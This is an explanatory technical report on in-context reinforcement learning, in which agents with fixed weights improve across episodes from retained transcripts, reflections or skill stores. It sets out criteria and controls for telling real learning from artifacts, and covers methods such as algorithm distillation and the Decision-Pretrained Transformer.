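# In-context reinforcement learning across episodes: retained transcripts, verbal reflections and reusable skills

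## Episodes, resets and two ways for an agent to improve

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. For most of the field's history, a training algorithm has improved the agent by slightly adjusting its weights, the numbers inside a neural network, after each batch of experience. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed. The agent improves over repeated attempts because its input on each new attempt includes a record of the earlier ones, or something drawn from that record. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work from 2016, though the name came several years later. Language models have made the approach easy to try, because a log of past attempts is text that can be added to the model's input.

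### States, actions, rewards and episodes

The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), formalizes the problem in a chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each discrete time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its current situation, and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. Sutton and Barto include the computation of the reward in the environment, even when the agent fully knows how it works. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Learning means changing the policy based on experience.

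The agent's objective is the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards from now to the last step: G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.39. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". Below, unless stated otherwise, "myopic" has a wider sense and describes an agent whose objective includes only reward from the current episode.

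An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a single game or one trip through a maze. It ends in a terminal state, and a reset then puts the environment back into a standard starting state or one drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The next episode begins independently of how the last one ended, so nothing the agent did to its surroundings carries over.

The designer partly decides where an episode ends. Sutton and Barto give the example of a cart that must balance a hinged pole, which is set upright again after every fall. Each attempt can be an episode, with a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, or the whole series can be a single continuing task, with a reward of −1 at each fall and future rewards discounted. The physics is the same, but an action's return includes falls after the next reset only in the continuing version.

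### The Dark Room

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small task called Dark Room, which is a convenient running example. The room is a 9-by-9 grid in which one cell is the goal. The agent starts every episode at the centre and has 20 steps. On each step it can move one cell left, right, up or down, or stay put. It sees its own coordinates but can locate the goal only through the reward, which is 1 whenever it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The goal stays in the same cell across episodes and moves only when the experimenter draws a new task.

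In 20 steps the agent can visit at most 21 of the 81 cells, counting the one it starts on. If it keeps nothing between episodes, it can't tell which parts of the room it has already searched, so its chance of finding a randomly placed goal is never better than about one in four, however many episodes it plays. With a record of the cells it has visited, it can find any goal within four well-planned episodes, because the room without its centre divides into four blocks of 4 by 5 cells, each adjoining the centre and taking exactly 20 steps to cover. Once it has found the goal, it can walk straight there in later episodes, in at most eight steps from the centre, and stay. If standing on the goal counts as reaching it, even a goal in the far corner then yields a return of 13 per episode.

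A policy that depends on position alone cannot do this, because the right move from a given cell depends on where the goal is, and that information is in the history but not in the current observation.

Laskin and colleagues deliberately kept the task small. They wanted environments with many possible tasks, observations that reveal little about which task the agent faces, and episodes short enough for several to fit into the input of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They did not use Atari games, partly because a single game can run to thousands of steps. A harder version of Dark Room has a grid of 17 by 17 cells and gives its reward only once, so nearly all the recorded rewards are zero. Their transformer had learned to imitate the training histories of other agents, and in these rooms it increased its return from episode to episode with its weights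 fixed.

### Weights and context

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of weights, which is called the forward pass. Training usually adds a backward pass, which computes how changing each weight would affect the result, and then adjusts the weights accordingly. Moeini and colleagues point out that an agent needs only the forward pass to select an action, whereas updating a large network takes a lot of memory and computation.

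A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. A developer can turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that gives it a task description and the log so far, carries out whatever action the model writes, and adds the outcome to the log. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once. In-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 made widely known in 2020, is the ability to learn a task from that text. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the model handles a similar new case without any change to its weights. Laskin and colleagues distinguish this learning from examples supplied by someone else from a rarer "incremental" kind, in which the model learns from its own trial and error.

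An agent can therefore store what it has learned in its weights or in its context. If a Dark Room goal is two cells to the right of the centre and three below it, training the weights on that one goal makes moves right and down more probable until the route is fixed in the network, which is useless once the goal moves. Laskin and colleagues collected their data from conventional algorithms that ended up with a separate set of weights for every task. In the context, the same knowledge can be a single log line showing a reward of 1 at the goal's coordinates. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) describes adding a past episode to the context as the counterpart of training on that episode in the ordinary method.

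A reset acts on the environment, and whoever runs the agent decides separately what happens to its weights and context. By default the weights persist, so any training step between two episodes has a lasting effect, but the context is cleared. The new episode opens with only the task description, so an agent that has just found the goal starts again at the centre of the room with no record of having found it.

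In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues keep the entire transcript of earlier episodes in the language model's context window. They draw a fresh starting state for each episode but leave the task's rules and rewards unchanged. They stopped at three episodes per task because the models they trained had a window of 32,768 tokens. Monea and colleagues drop the oldest episodes when the window is full, so the agent can lose what it learned from them, a kind of loss that has no exact equivalent when learning is stored in the weights.

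A designer can use both stores at once. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did so before transformers existed, using a recurrent network, which carries a "hidden state" from step to step. It preserved the hidden state from one episode to the next and wiped it when a new task began. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights change only once every K episodes, and the agent adapts quickly in between through its hidden state.

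### What the name covers

"In-context reinforcement learning" refers to two different kinds of system. Laskin and colleagues, who coined the term, meant sequence models trained for the purpose, usually small ones trained only on games or simulated tasks. Researchers still use the term this way. For example, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) studies a GPT-2-style transformer whose entire input is a list of actions and their rewards, with each pair packed into one token. For such systems, Moeini and colleagues report the working hypothesis that the forward pass carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm on the history it receives. As a sign of this, they look for performance that rises as information about the task accumulates in the context.

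Other researchers apply the same name to ordinary language models that have had no special training of this sort. Monea and colleagues had models sort customer queries and similar texts into categories and told them after each answer whether it was right. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put all of a model's previous responses to a problem back into the prompt, each with its numerical reward, and asked for another response. Since nobody trained these models to learn this way, the label rests on their behaviour. Song and colleagues call their evidence a "duck test", meaning that the process looks like reinforcement learning in the respects they checked. The distinction between the two kinds has also become less sharp, because Lin and colleagues train a general language model specifically to learn across episodes.

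In both uses of the term, an agent improves from reward or other feedback on its own actions, and the improvement is stored in its context while its weights stay fixed. The rest of this report uses the term in this shared sense.

### Episode and trial

These papers use some terms differently, most confusingly "trial". Duan and colleagues define a trial as a series of episodes on one fixed task. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) follow them in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* and offer "lifetime" as a synonym. In *Reflexion*, where the agent writes itself notes after a failure, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) use "trial" for a single attempt. The twelve consecutive "trials" in one of their experiments are therefore twelve episodes, which together make up one trial in Duan and colleagues' sense. "Episode" is used more consistently, but an episode can be as long as a whole game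 or as short as one answer.

| Work | Its word | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | trial | a series of episodes on one task |
| Beck and colleagues | trial, lifetime | a series of episodes on one task |
| Shinn and colleagues | trial | a single episode |
| Lin and colleagues | trial | a single episode |
| Laskin and colleagues | trial | one choice in a betting task; elsewhere ten or thirty episodes |
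| Song and colleagues | episode | one complete response to a problem |
| Monea and colleagues | episode | one prediction and its reward |

From here on, an episode, or attempt, is one run of a task from a reset to its end. A trial is a sequence of episodes on the same task during which the agent keeps what it has seen. Ten rounds of Dark Room with the goal in the same place are ten episodes, but they form a trial only if the agent has some information from earlier rounds in the later ones.

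Beck and colleagues observe that a whole trial can be formally redescribed as a single episode of a larger problem, in which the identity of the task is a hidden part of the state and the end of an inner episode is just another transition. Ten rounds of Dark Room, for example, become one episode of 200 steps in which the agent starts again from the centre after every 20 steps. This redescription alone does not establish whether a given series of attempts really works as one learning process.

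### What can survive a reset

The retained store is whatever survives the reset and reaches the agent later. Its forms differ mainly in how much the raw experience is processed before the agent receives it as text or code.

- A transcript is the record itself: in Dark Room, every coordinate, move and reward of the earlier episodes.
- A reflection is a text that a language model writes about a finished attempt, for instance that the left half of the room is empty; Shinn and colleagues usually keep between one and three of them.
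- An experience bank is a collection of past cases or lessons from which the agent receives the ones that seem relevant to the task at hand.
- A playbook is a structured, editable list of lessons that goes into the context on every task.
- A skill library holds reusable procedures, often as program code, such as a routine that sweeps one block of the room wherever the goal may be.
- A revised prompt is a new version of the agent's standing instructions, which a person or another model rewrites according to how earlier episodes went.

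## When repeated attempts become one learning process

Whether a series of attempts works as one learning process depends on what the agent does with its past. Laskin and colleagues offer a definition to start from. They call an agent's record of observations, actions and rewards its history, and they define an algorithm as a policy conditioned on a long history:

P: H ∪ O → Δ(A)

H is the set of possible histories, O the set of observations and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over actions. "Long" means long enough to span learning updates, for instance across episodes. Such an agent can act differently in its tenth episode than in its first.

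The definition covers even a policy that receives ten episodes of history and ignores them, or one that gets worse as the history grows. Laskin and colleagues discuss a real case of the first sort. Gato, a transformer trained to imitate recorded play through "policy distillation", can infer from its context which task it faces, but it doesn't improve by trial and error. They suspect this is due to the training data, because either the recorded agents had already finished learning or the model's context was too short to capture their progress.

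### Four conditions

A stricter criterion can be built from four causal conditions. Repeated attempts form one learning process to the extent that:

1. something from an earlier episode survives the reset and reaches the agent;
2. its content depends on what happened in that episode, including the feedback;
3. the agent's later actions depend on that content;
4. the agent performs better because of it.

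In Dark Room, a log line that records the goal's coordinates can meet all four conditions. If the goal had been elsewhere, the line would be different and the agent would walk to a different cell. Without the line, the agent would have to search. Any of the conditions can fail, however. For example, an agent may ignore a correct note or follow a wrong one.

The first two conditions are the easiest to observe and the least informative. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through long streams of related tasks, points out that a change in stored memories and skills shows that the agent has recorded something, but not that its later decisions will be better. For example, Lin and colleagues gave full transcripts of earlier episodes to two trained versions of the same model. The version trained on single episodes levelled off or got worse from one episode to the next, while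 the version trained across episodes kept improving.

All four conditions concern learning. An agent can meet them whether or not it has an incentive to give up reward in one episode for the sake of a later one.

### Applying the criterion

Independent retries fail the first condition. A fixed prompt meets it and may help a great deal, but fails the second because its text doesn't depend on what the agent has done. If a developer reads the failures and rewrites the prompt, the larger system that includes the developer meets the second condition.

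A transcript with its rewards removed is harder to classify. In Dark Room it still shows which cells the agent has visited, and if the agent stood still for the last ten steps of an episode, the transcript also reveals the goal. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses programming tasks in which an episode is one complete program and the reward is the share of unit tests it passes, so a transcript without rewards contains no feedback. A model with 9 billion parameters ran for 50 episodes per task with up to ten of its earlier programs in context. The rewards shown with them were true, random, flipped (so that the best program carried the worst score) or absent. In all four versions the model did clearly better than with an empty context. Random and absent rewards worked about as well as true ones, and flipped rewards did only slightly worse.

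By the criterion, the model without rewards was adapting to its own past output, but it met the second condition only in part, because the store did not reflect how well the earlier programs had done. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this setting is closer to ordinary in-context learning than to reinforcement learning. In experiments by Song, Moeini and colleagues, by contrast, performance dropped when the reward was absent. Both results may be right, since they come from different tasks and models. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained specifically to learn from reward in context, and they acknowledge that other prompts might make models more responsive to reward.

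When many tasks share a lesson store, it makes sense to decide which episodes belong together by checking, for each pair of tasks, whether a lesson from one improves performance on the other. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. An agent had to create a project on a GitLab site and add members to it, but it repeatedly mistook a documentation link for the membership page. The lesson from those attempts raised the success rate on each of four similar tasks from 0 of 8 to 8 of 8.

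This is a selected example, and shared stores can also do harm. Song, Wu and colleagues also ran two existing memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, through a sequence of 450 software tasks. Both methods helped the agent at first, but it later did worse with them than without memory, on both early and unseen tasks, even as the stores kept growing. The team was promoting a rival method, so an independent replication would be useful. If the decline is real, the later episodes still depend on the earlier ones, but the fourth condition fails.

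The last case is a store written by another agent. Laskin and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as extracting a good policy from data that another agent gathered. An agent reading such data may improve, but not through its own trial and error, and its behaviour alone may not show where the improvement came from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied a multi-agent system that used both trajectories curated in advance and trajectories it had collected itself. Tampering with either kind lowered performance on household tasks in a text simulation.

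With fixed weights, there is little difference between "another agent" and "the same agent earlier", because after a reset only the store distinguishes an experienced copy of the model from a fresh one. The writer and reader can together form one learning process, even if neither does so alone, as long as the results of later episodes are written back to the store.

### Matters of degree

Most of the conditions are matters of degree. A store may keep three episodes or three hundred, and feedback may largely determine the agent's next action or barely affect it. Kwon and colleagues measured the effect of feedback. Showing the model its lowest-scoring earlier program raised that program's log-probability by an average of 0.416 per token, compared with leaving it out. Attaching rewards to the stored programs, whether true or flipped, changed this figure by at most 0.058, about 14% as much. The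 changes went in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but a bad score did not cancel the increase from showing the program.

The answer can also vary by task for the same agent. Zhao and colleagues note that on knowledge-heavy questions a model often succeeds using what it learned in training, so the store adds little.

### Why a rising count of solved tasks proves nothing

Many evaluations report the share of tasks that an agent has solved at least once after k attempts. This share cannot fall as k grows, because a solved task stays solved, but it can rise without any learning. If an agent remembers nothing and has a 30% chance of solving each task on every attempt, the expected share rises from 30% after one attempt to 51% after two and 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% after three.

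An obvious remedy is to look at the success rate among the tasks still unsolved. For this agent it stays at 30%, so one might take a flat rate as the sign of no learning. But that holds only if all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its first-attempt average is again 30%, but the easy tasks soon drop out. For 100 tasks and an agent without memory, the expected numbers are:

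| Attempt | Equal tasks: unsolved before | Solved now | Rate | Mixed tasks: unsolved before | Solved now | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 70 | 21 | 30% | 70 | 12 | 17% |
| 3 | 49 | 14.7 | 30% | 58 | 4.8 | 8% |

On the mixed set, an agent that still solves 30% of the remaining tasks on its second attempt solves 21 more tasks, compared with 12 from retrying alone. A success rate that stays flat across attempts can therefore be evidence of learning, and so can one that falls more slowly than it would without memory.

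*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the expected share of tasks solved within k attempts as 1 − E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ], where pᵢ is the success probability of task i and E is the average over tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the number of tasks with very small pᵢ determines how the curve behaves after many attempts. The chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially for a single task, but averaged over a varied set of tasks it can shrink as a power law, k^(−α), which is much slower. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that each halving of the failures multiplies the number of attempts needed by 2^(1/α), which is four when α is 0.5. Tasks that the agent can never solve also limit the share it can reach.

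The chance of success can vary widely between real tasks. Song, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol without memory on four websites from the WebArena benchmark. It succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. If every task had the same 64.3% chance of success, eight attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of them. The baseline therefore has to come from memoryless runs on the same tasks, because it can't be calculated from the average success rate alone.

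### In-context regret

The reward earned in each episode is a better guide than the count of tasks ever solved. Lin and colleagues add it up over a trial. Let G₁, …, G_T be the returns of T episodes on a task M, and let J⋆(M) be the highest expected return per episode that any policy could achieve on it. The in-context regret is

Reg_T(M) = T · J⋆(M) − E[G₁ + … + G_T],

where E averages over chance in the environment and in the agent's choices. It measures how much reward the agent has lost compared with one that played the task optimally from the start.

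In Dark Room with the goal in a far corner, the best possible return is 13. One agent keeps a log and sweeps one 4-by-5 block of the room per episode. If the goal is in the second block and the sweep reaches the corner on its last step, the returns are 0, 1, 13, 13 and so on. Regret is 13 after the first episode and 25 after the second, and then stops growing. Another agent keeps no log and picks a block at random each time. It reaches the corner in one episode out of four, for an average return of 0.25, so its expected regret grows by 12.75 per episode, to 127.5 after ten. Even the first agent can't avoid some regret, because it has to search for the goal while the optimal policy goes straight there.

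Two agents can have the same total regret at a given moment even if only one of them is learning. Suppose that success earns 1 and the best policy always succeeds. An agent with success chances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 over three episodes has a regret of 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2. An agent that stays at 0.6 throughout also has a regret of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, because its better start makes up for its lack of improvement. If the first agent remains at 0.9, its regret after ten episodes is 1.9, compared with 4.0 for the second.

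With fixed weights, independent resets and an empty store, every episode on a given task has the same expected return, so cumulative regret grows linearly. If that growth slows, something retained across resets has helped, though possibly for a reason unrelated to its content.

### Controls that isolate learning

Erasing the store between episodes is the basic control, and Li, Qiu and colleagues use it as a baseline in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules. But erasing the store removes both the information and a block of text from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues separated these effects. In ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only condensed lessons, removing the lessons lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols made little difference and sometimes improved results slightly. With erasure alone, an experimenter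 would have attributed the benefit to the lessons' content. The content of raw transcripts mattered more in the other systems the team tested, where emptying the transcripts or substituting ones from unrelated tasks usually caused a large drop in performance.

Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, tested an agent driving a simulated car as it merged onto a highway. The agent filled its memory during eight practice episodes and then drove with the memory frozen. It avoided a collision in 51% of runs without memory and in 66% or 67% with either of two memory designs. With irrelevant filler of matching length the rate was 80%, and with a single 15-token instruction to be cautious it was 98%. Jia and Li then repeated the practice phase with ten separate sets of episodes. Each memory design beat the agent without memory on only one of the ten,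 the set behind the original result, and on average memory lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points. A single comparison can therefore easily suggest learning where there is none. The evidence comes from one simulator and mainly one small model, GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't show that driving memories fail in general.

Shuffling what an agent has stored keeps the content but destroys the order of events. If the agent had worked out which action led to which result, it should perform worse after the shuffle. In Kwon and colleagues' programming tasks, shuffling the middle lines of the stored programs lowered the average score only from 0.245 to 0.243.

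Replacing the model's history with another store of attempts tests different things depending on where those attempts came from. Attempts at a different task cut the score to 0.122, so relevance to the task mattered. Attempts at the same task that the model had made independently, without seeing any history, gave 0.250. The model's own accumulated history did no better than these independent attempts, which is hard to reconcile with each episode building on the last. Kwon and colleagues instead kept the attempts and changed only the feedback, across 360 combinations of task and model. True rewards beat random rewards, flipped rewards and no memory in only 14 of them, though this count may understate the effect of reward because it treats ties as insensitivity.

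Comparisons also need equal sampling budgets. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued for this after finding that elaborate agents did no better on a set of programming problems than simple strategies such as retrying, and that Reflexion cost over 50% more than one of those strategies. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave every method six attempts at computer tasks. On a simulated shopping site, Reflexion solved 55% of tasks with one model, compared with 39% for plain retries, but with another model it solved 46%, compared with 50%. None of the three methods for writing and revising lessons beat retrying in every setting. The methods being compared must also receive the same feedback. Solving a task once in eight attempts is useful in practice only if something identifies the successful attempt, and a memory method that receives correct answers while building its store has an advantage over plain retrying.

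Finally, an experimenter can change the instance and keep the rules. An agent that has found the goal in Dark Room can get the maximum score by repeating one route. If the goal instead moves to a new place along the walls after every episode, the old route no longer works, but an agent that has learned the pattern can skip the middle of the room. Its advantage over an agent with an erased store measures what it has learned about the rule.

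## Algorithm distillation

Algorithm distillation trains a network to improve from the record of its own earlier episodes without further changes to its weights. An ordinary reinforcement learning run produces a record of an agent's progress from random early episodes to competent late ones. Laskin and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to continue such records would have to learn how agents improve.

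### How the method works

1. Choose an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source algorithm, and use it to train a separate agent from scratch on each of many tasks, such as Dark Room with the goal in a different cell each time.
2. Save everything that each agent observed, did and earned, in order, from its first episode to its last. This is its learning history.
3. Draw random stretches from these histories, each long enough to span several episodes, and train a causal transformer to predict every action in a stretch from what came before it. "Causal" means that the network has no access to anything later in the sequence.
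4. Freeze the weights and give the transformer a new task with an empty context. Its own observations, actions and rewards then fill the context, and the oldest ones drop out when there is no more room.

The third step minimizes the following loss, where θ stands for the transformer's weights:

L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

The sums run over all tasks n and all steps t of each history. The term aₜ is the action the source agent took, oₜ is what it observed at that step, and hₜ₋₁ is its whole history up to the previous step. The loss is low when the transformer gives a high probability to the action the agent took. Rewards appear only in the history, as part of the input, and the loss does not directly maximize them.

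The transformer nevertheless has to represent improvement to predict well. Suppose the source agent chose the better of two actions half the time over the last few episodes, and will choose it 55% of the time after a little more learning. The transformer's average loss is lowest if it assigns that action a probability of 55%. If it copies the behaviour in its context and predicts 50%, its loss is about 0.005 higher per prediction. The best predictor therefore infers the agent's current policy from the context and then predicts how a little more learning would change it. Laskin and colleagues call this second step the policy improvement operator.

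On a new task, the transformer's context contains its own attempts. The transformer predicts what a slightly more experienced learner would do and takes that action. The results enter the context, so the next prediction is based on a slightly better record.

### Experiments

The first test was a bandit task, in which the agent chose among ten "arms" 100 times and each arm had its own odds of giving a reward. The source algorithm was upper confidence bound (UCB), which scores each arm by an optimistic estimate of its value and so tries arms it has little data on. The odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in training, and the even-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in the test. The distilled transformer learned the reversed tasks nearly as well as UCB. RL², the recurrent network that trains directly on reward over several episodes, did well on tasks like those in training but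 generalized less well to the reversed ones.

Song and colleagues argue from this result that the transformer can't have memorized its training tasks, and take this as support for the hypothesis that its forward pass runs a reinforcement learning algorithm. The result rules out a fixed preference for odd arms. But the other 5% of training cases presumably favoured even arms, so the transformer would have seen some reversed tasks in training, though rarely. UCB's choices also don't depend on how the arms are numbered, so an accurate imitation of UCB should handle the reversal too.

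In both Dark Room and its larger, hard version, the distilled transformer reached the same final return as RL², which Laskin and colleagues had trained for a billion steps and treated as an approximate upper limit.

Key-to-Door adds a second stage. The agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and it earns a reward of 1 for each. Each can be in any of 81 cells, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer came close to the best possible return on test tasks, most of which were not in its training data. These tasks were new combinations of familiar cells in the same room, so the result shows generalization within one family of tasks.

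The last environment, Watermaze, is a 3D simulation of a classic navigation experiment. The agent sees only a first-person image of 72 by 96 pixels and must find a hidden platform, using coloured patterns on the walls as landmarks. The platform can be anywhere in a continuous space, so the number of tasks is infinite. The transformer came within 13% of RL².

The most informative comparison is with expert distillation, which uses the same transformer and multi-episode contexts but trains only on the behaviour of fully trained experts. Its return stayed flat or fell in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. An expert walks straight to the goal, so a model trained on its behaviour sees no examples of searching for an unknown goal. In Key-to-Door, return improved slightly because the agent starts each episode in a random place, sometimes next to the key. Since the two methods differ only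 in their data, the benefit of algorithm distillation must come from the learning progress in its training histories.

Laskin and colleagues also gave both models part of a source agent's history in Dark Room as starting context. The expert distillation model improved slightly on the behaviour in that history and then levelled off. The algorithm distillation model kept improving until it was nearly optimal, and it got there sooner when the initial behaviour was better.

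### How much context and how many tasks

Laskin and colleagues trained the transformer with different context lengths and found the first signs of learning when the context was about one episode long, enough to still hold most of the previous episode at the start of a new one. Near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. They name Dark Room as the environment in their text but Key-to-Door in the figure's caption, so two to four episodes could mean 40 to 80 steps (Dark Room) or 100 to 200 (Key-to-Door).

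The number of training tasks also mattered. In Key-to-Door, models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in context on the test tasks. Models trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes but performed poorly overall. The best models were trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, about 18% and 37% of the total.

### Why the copy can learn faster than the original

The distilled transformer needed far fewer steps on a new task than the source algorithm did because of how its training data was recorded. In the Dark Room experiments, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and all of them contributed to one shared set of weights, so each copy benefited from the experience of the other 99. Laskin and colleagues saved every copy's history separately, and in a single history the agent seems to learn a great deal from few steps. If 100 copies need a million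 steps between them, for example, each history is only 10,000 steps long. The transformer learns to imitate that pace while acting alone.

In a second experiment, Laskin and colleagues trained a source agent without parallel copies for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks. They kept only every tenth episode, which shortened each history to 200 episodes. A transformer trained on these histories learned much faster than the source agent.

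These figures count only the steps on the new task. The 2,048 source runs took up to about 205 million steps (2,048 × 2,000 × 50), so the method saves experience only if the transformer is then used on enough new tasks. The source algorithm also had slightly higher final performance.

### Predicting the best action

Algorithm distillation predicts what a learner did next. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to predict what the learner should have done. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives a dataset D of interactions with one task, together with a state s from the same task, and predicts the action a* that an optimal policy for that task would take in s. For each example the loss is

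− Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ),

where Dⱼ is the first j interactions in D. The interactions can be random, so nobody has to record a learning process. On a new task, DPT starts with an empty dataset, draws each action from its predicted probabilities and adds every finished episode to D.

This objective contains no instruction to explore, but DPT explores anyway because it is uncertain about the task. Suppose that D shows 40 empty cells in a 10-by-10 Dark Room. The goal is then equally likely to be in any of the other 60 cells, and the best prediction of a* is a mixture of the first steps towards all of them:

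M_θ(a | s, D) ≈ Σ_τ p(τ | D) · π*_τ(a | s)

Here τ is a possible task, p(τ | D) is its probability given the data, and π*_τ is the optimal policy for it. Drawing an action from this mixture has the same effect as drawing one of the 60 cells and stepping towards it. This is posterior sampling, a well-studied Bayesian method in which an agent draws a task according to its probability given the data, then acts as if that task were the true one. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) also describes DPT's behaviour this way and adds that the sampled tasks get closer to the true task as the dataset grows.

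Lee and colleagues prove that the transformer is equivalent to posterior sampling if it fits its training distribution exactly and if the actions in the training datasets depend only on what an agent could have observed, not on hidden knowledge of the task. In episodes of more than one step, an agent that draws a new guess at every step may keep turning back, whereas posterior sampling keeps one guess for the whole episode. The proof therefore also gives the transformer the states and actions of the current episode, which ties it to its earlier guess. The version in their experiments lacks this input, so it only approximates posterior sampling.

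Under these assumptions, the expected regret over K episodes is at most on the order of H^(3/2) · S · √(AK), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This omits logarithmic terms and a factor for how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Because the bound grows with √K, quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the bound, and the average regret per episode tends to zero.

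In bandits with five arms, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling. In another experiment, the arms' rewards followed a hidden linear pattern, and the training datasets came from a Thompson sampler that did not use this pattern. DPT clearly beat that sampler and nearly matched an algorithm that was given the features behind the pattern.

Lee and colleagues then used a 10-by-10 Dark Room with episodes of 100 steps, training on 80 goals and testing on the other 20. Given a dataset of random walks with an average return of 1.1, DPT achieved a return of 61.5. Algorithm distillation did worse with random data because it had learned to improve somewhat on its context, not to act optimally straight away. DPT also found new goals faster when it started with no data.

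The comparison could be unfair, since DPT had trained on optimal actions and algorithm distillation had not. Lee and colleagues therefore trained both on the same histories from ordinary reinforcement learning agents and took DPT's target actions from those agents' learned policies. DPT still performed better. However, it needs a good action for every training example, which usually means solving every training task first.

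### Artificial histories

In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) showed that the improvement in a learning history can be artificial. They took a policy that was already good and made it act at random with probability ε, which started at 1 and fell a little after each action until the policy acted without noise for the last tenth of the data. The result looks like the record of an agent learning the task. A transformer trained on such records learned to find new goals in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and a version of Watermaze.

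In the two grid rooms, the policy was a program that was given the goal's location. Its noise faded on a fixed schedule, so none of the actions in these histories responded to reward. The rewards still help predict later actions because both depend on the goal's location, and this is apparently enough for the transformer to learn to use them. Algorithm distillation can thus produce an agent that learns from reward even when the policy that generated its training data did not.

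The policy doesn't have to be perfect either. When Zisman and colleagues stopped reducing the noise early, the best behaviour in the Dark Room data had an average return of 6.36, and the transformer reached 14.08 on unseen goals. In Key-to-Door, the transformer reached 1.74, compared with 1.0 for the data. When the data came from a policy at only 15% of the maximum, which seldom reached the door, the transformer learned to fetch the key but not to open the door. The transformer can do better overall than the data it learns from, but every part of the task has to appear in that data often enough.

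The speed of the artificial improvement also matters. In Key-to-Door, results were best when the noise faded over 2,000 episodes. With 200 episodes, the data contained too little exploration, and with 4,000 or 10,000, the improvement was probably too gradual to show up within the transformer's context. The loss function helps explain this. In the example with two actions, copying the context adds 0.005 to the loss per prediction if the agent is about to improve from 50% to 55%, but 0.131 if it is about to jump to 75%. Representing improvement therefore reduces the loss very little when the learner is slow. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports a similar trade-off when thinning out real histories: keeping too few episodes makes in-context learning unstable, while keeping too many requires more computation and can slow the learning.

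### Retrieval in place of whole episodes

Real tasks often have episodes of a thousand steps or more. Four such episodes contain 4,000 steps, 50 times as many as four episodes of Dark Room. A transformer's attention would need about 2,500 times as much compute, because that compute grows with the square of the sequence length.

*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) moved the history into an external memory. The agent cuts its past episodes into short pieces and stores them in a searchable index. As it acts, it looks up the pieces most similar to its current situation and favours those from high-return episodes. The transformer then predicts the next action from these pieces and the last 50 steps. The rival methods had two whole episodes in context, or between 200 and 2,000 steps.

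In Dark Room, the retrieval agent beat both algorithm distillation and DPT. It was nearly optimal on a 10-by-10 grid. On larger grids it kept improving but didn't reach the optimum, while the other methods made little progress. It was also the only method to improve across episodes in a set of unfamiliar mazes, where its average reward was about 0.4, compared with 0.65 in the mazes it had trained on.

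Results on harder tasks were mostly negative. Schmied and colleagues tested all the methods on two sets of simulated robot tasks and a collection of video games. The retrieval agent often had the highest average score on tasks outside its training set, but no method improved from episode to episode on those tasks. By the criterion of the previous section, the higher scores are not evidence of learning across episodes.

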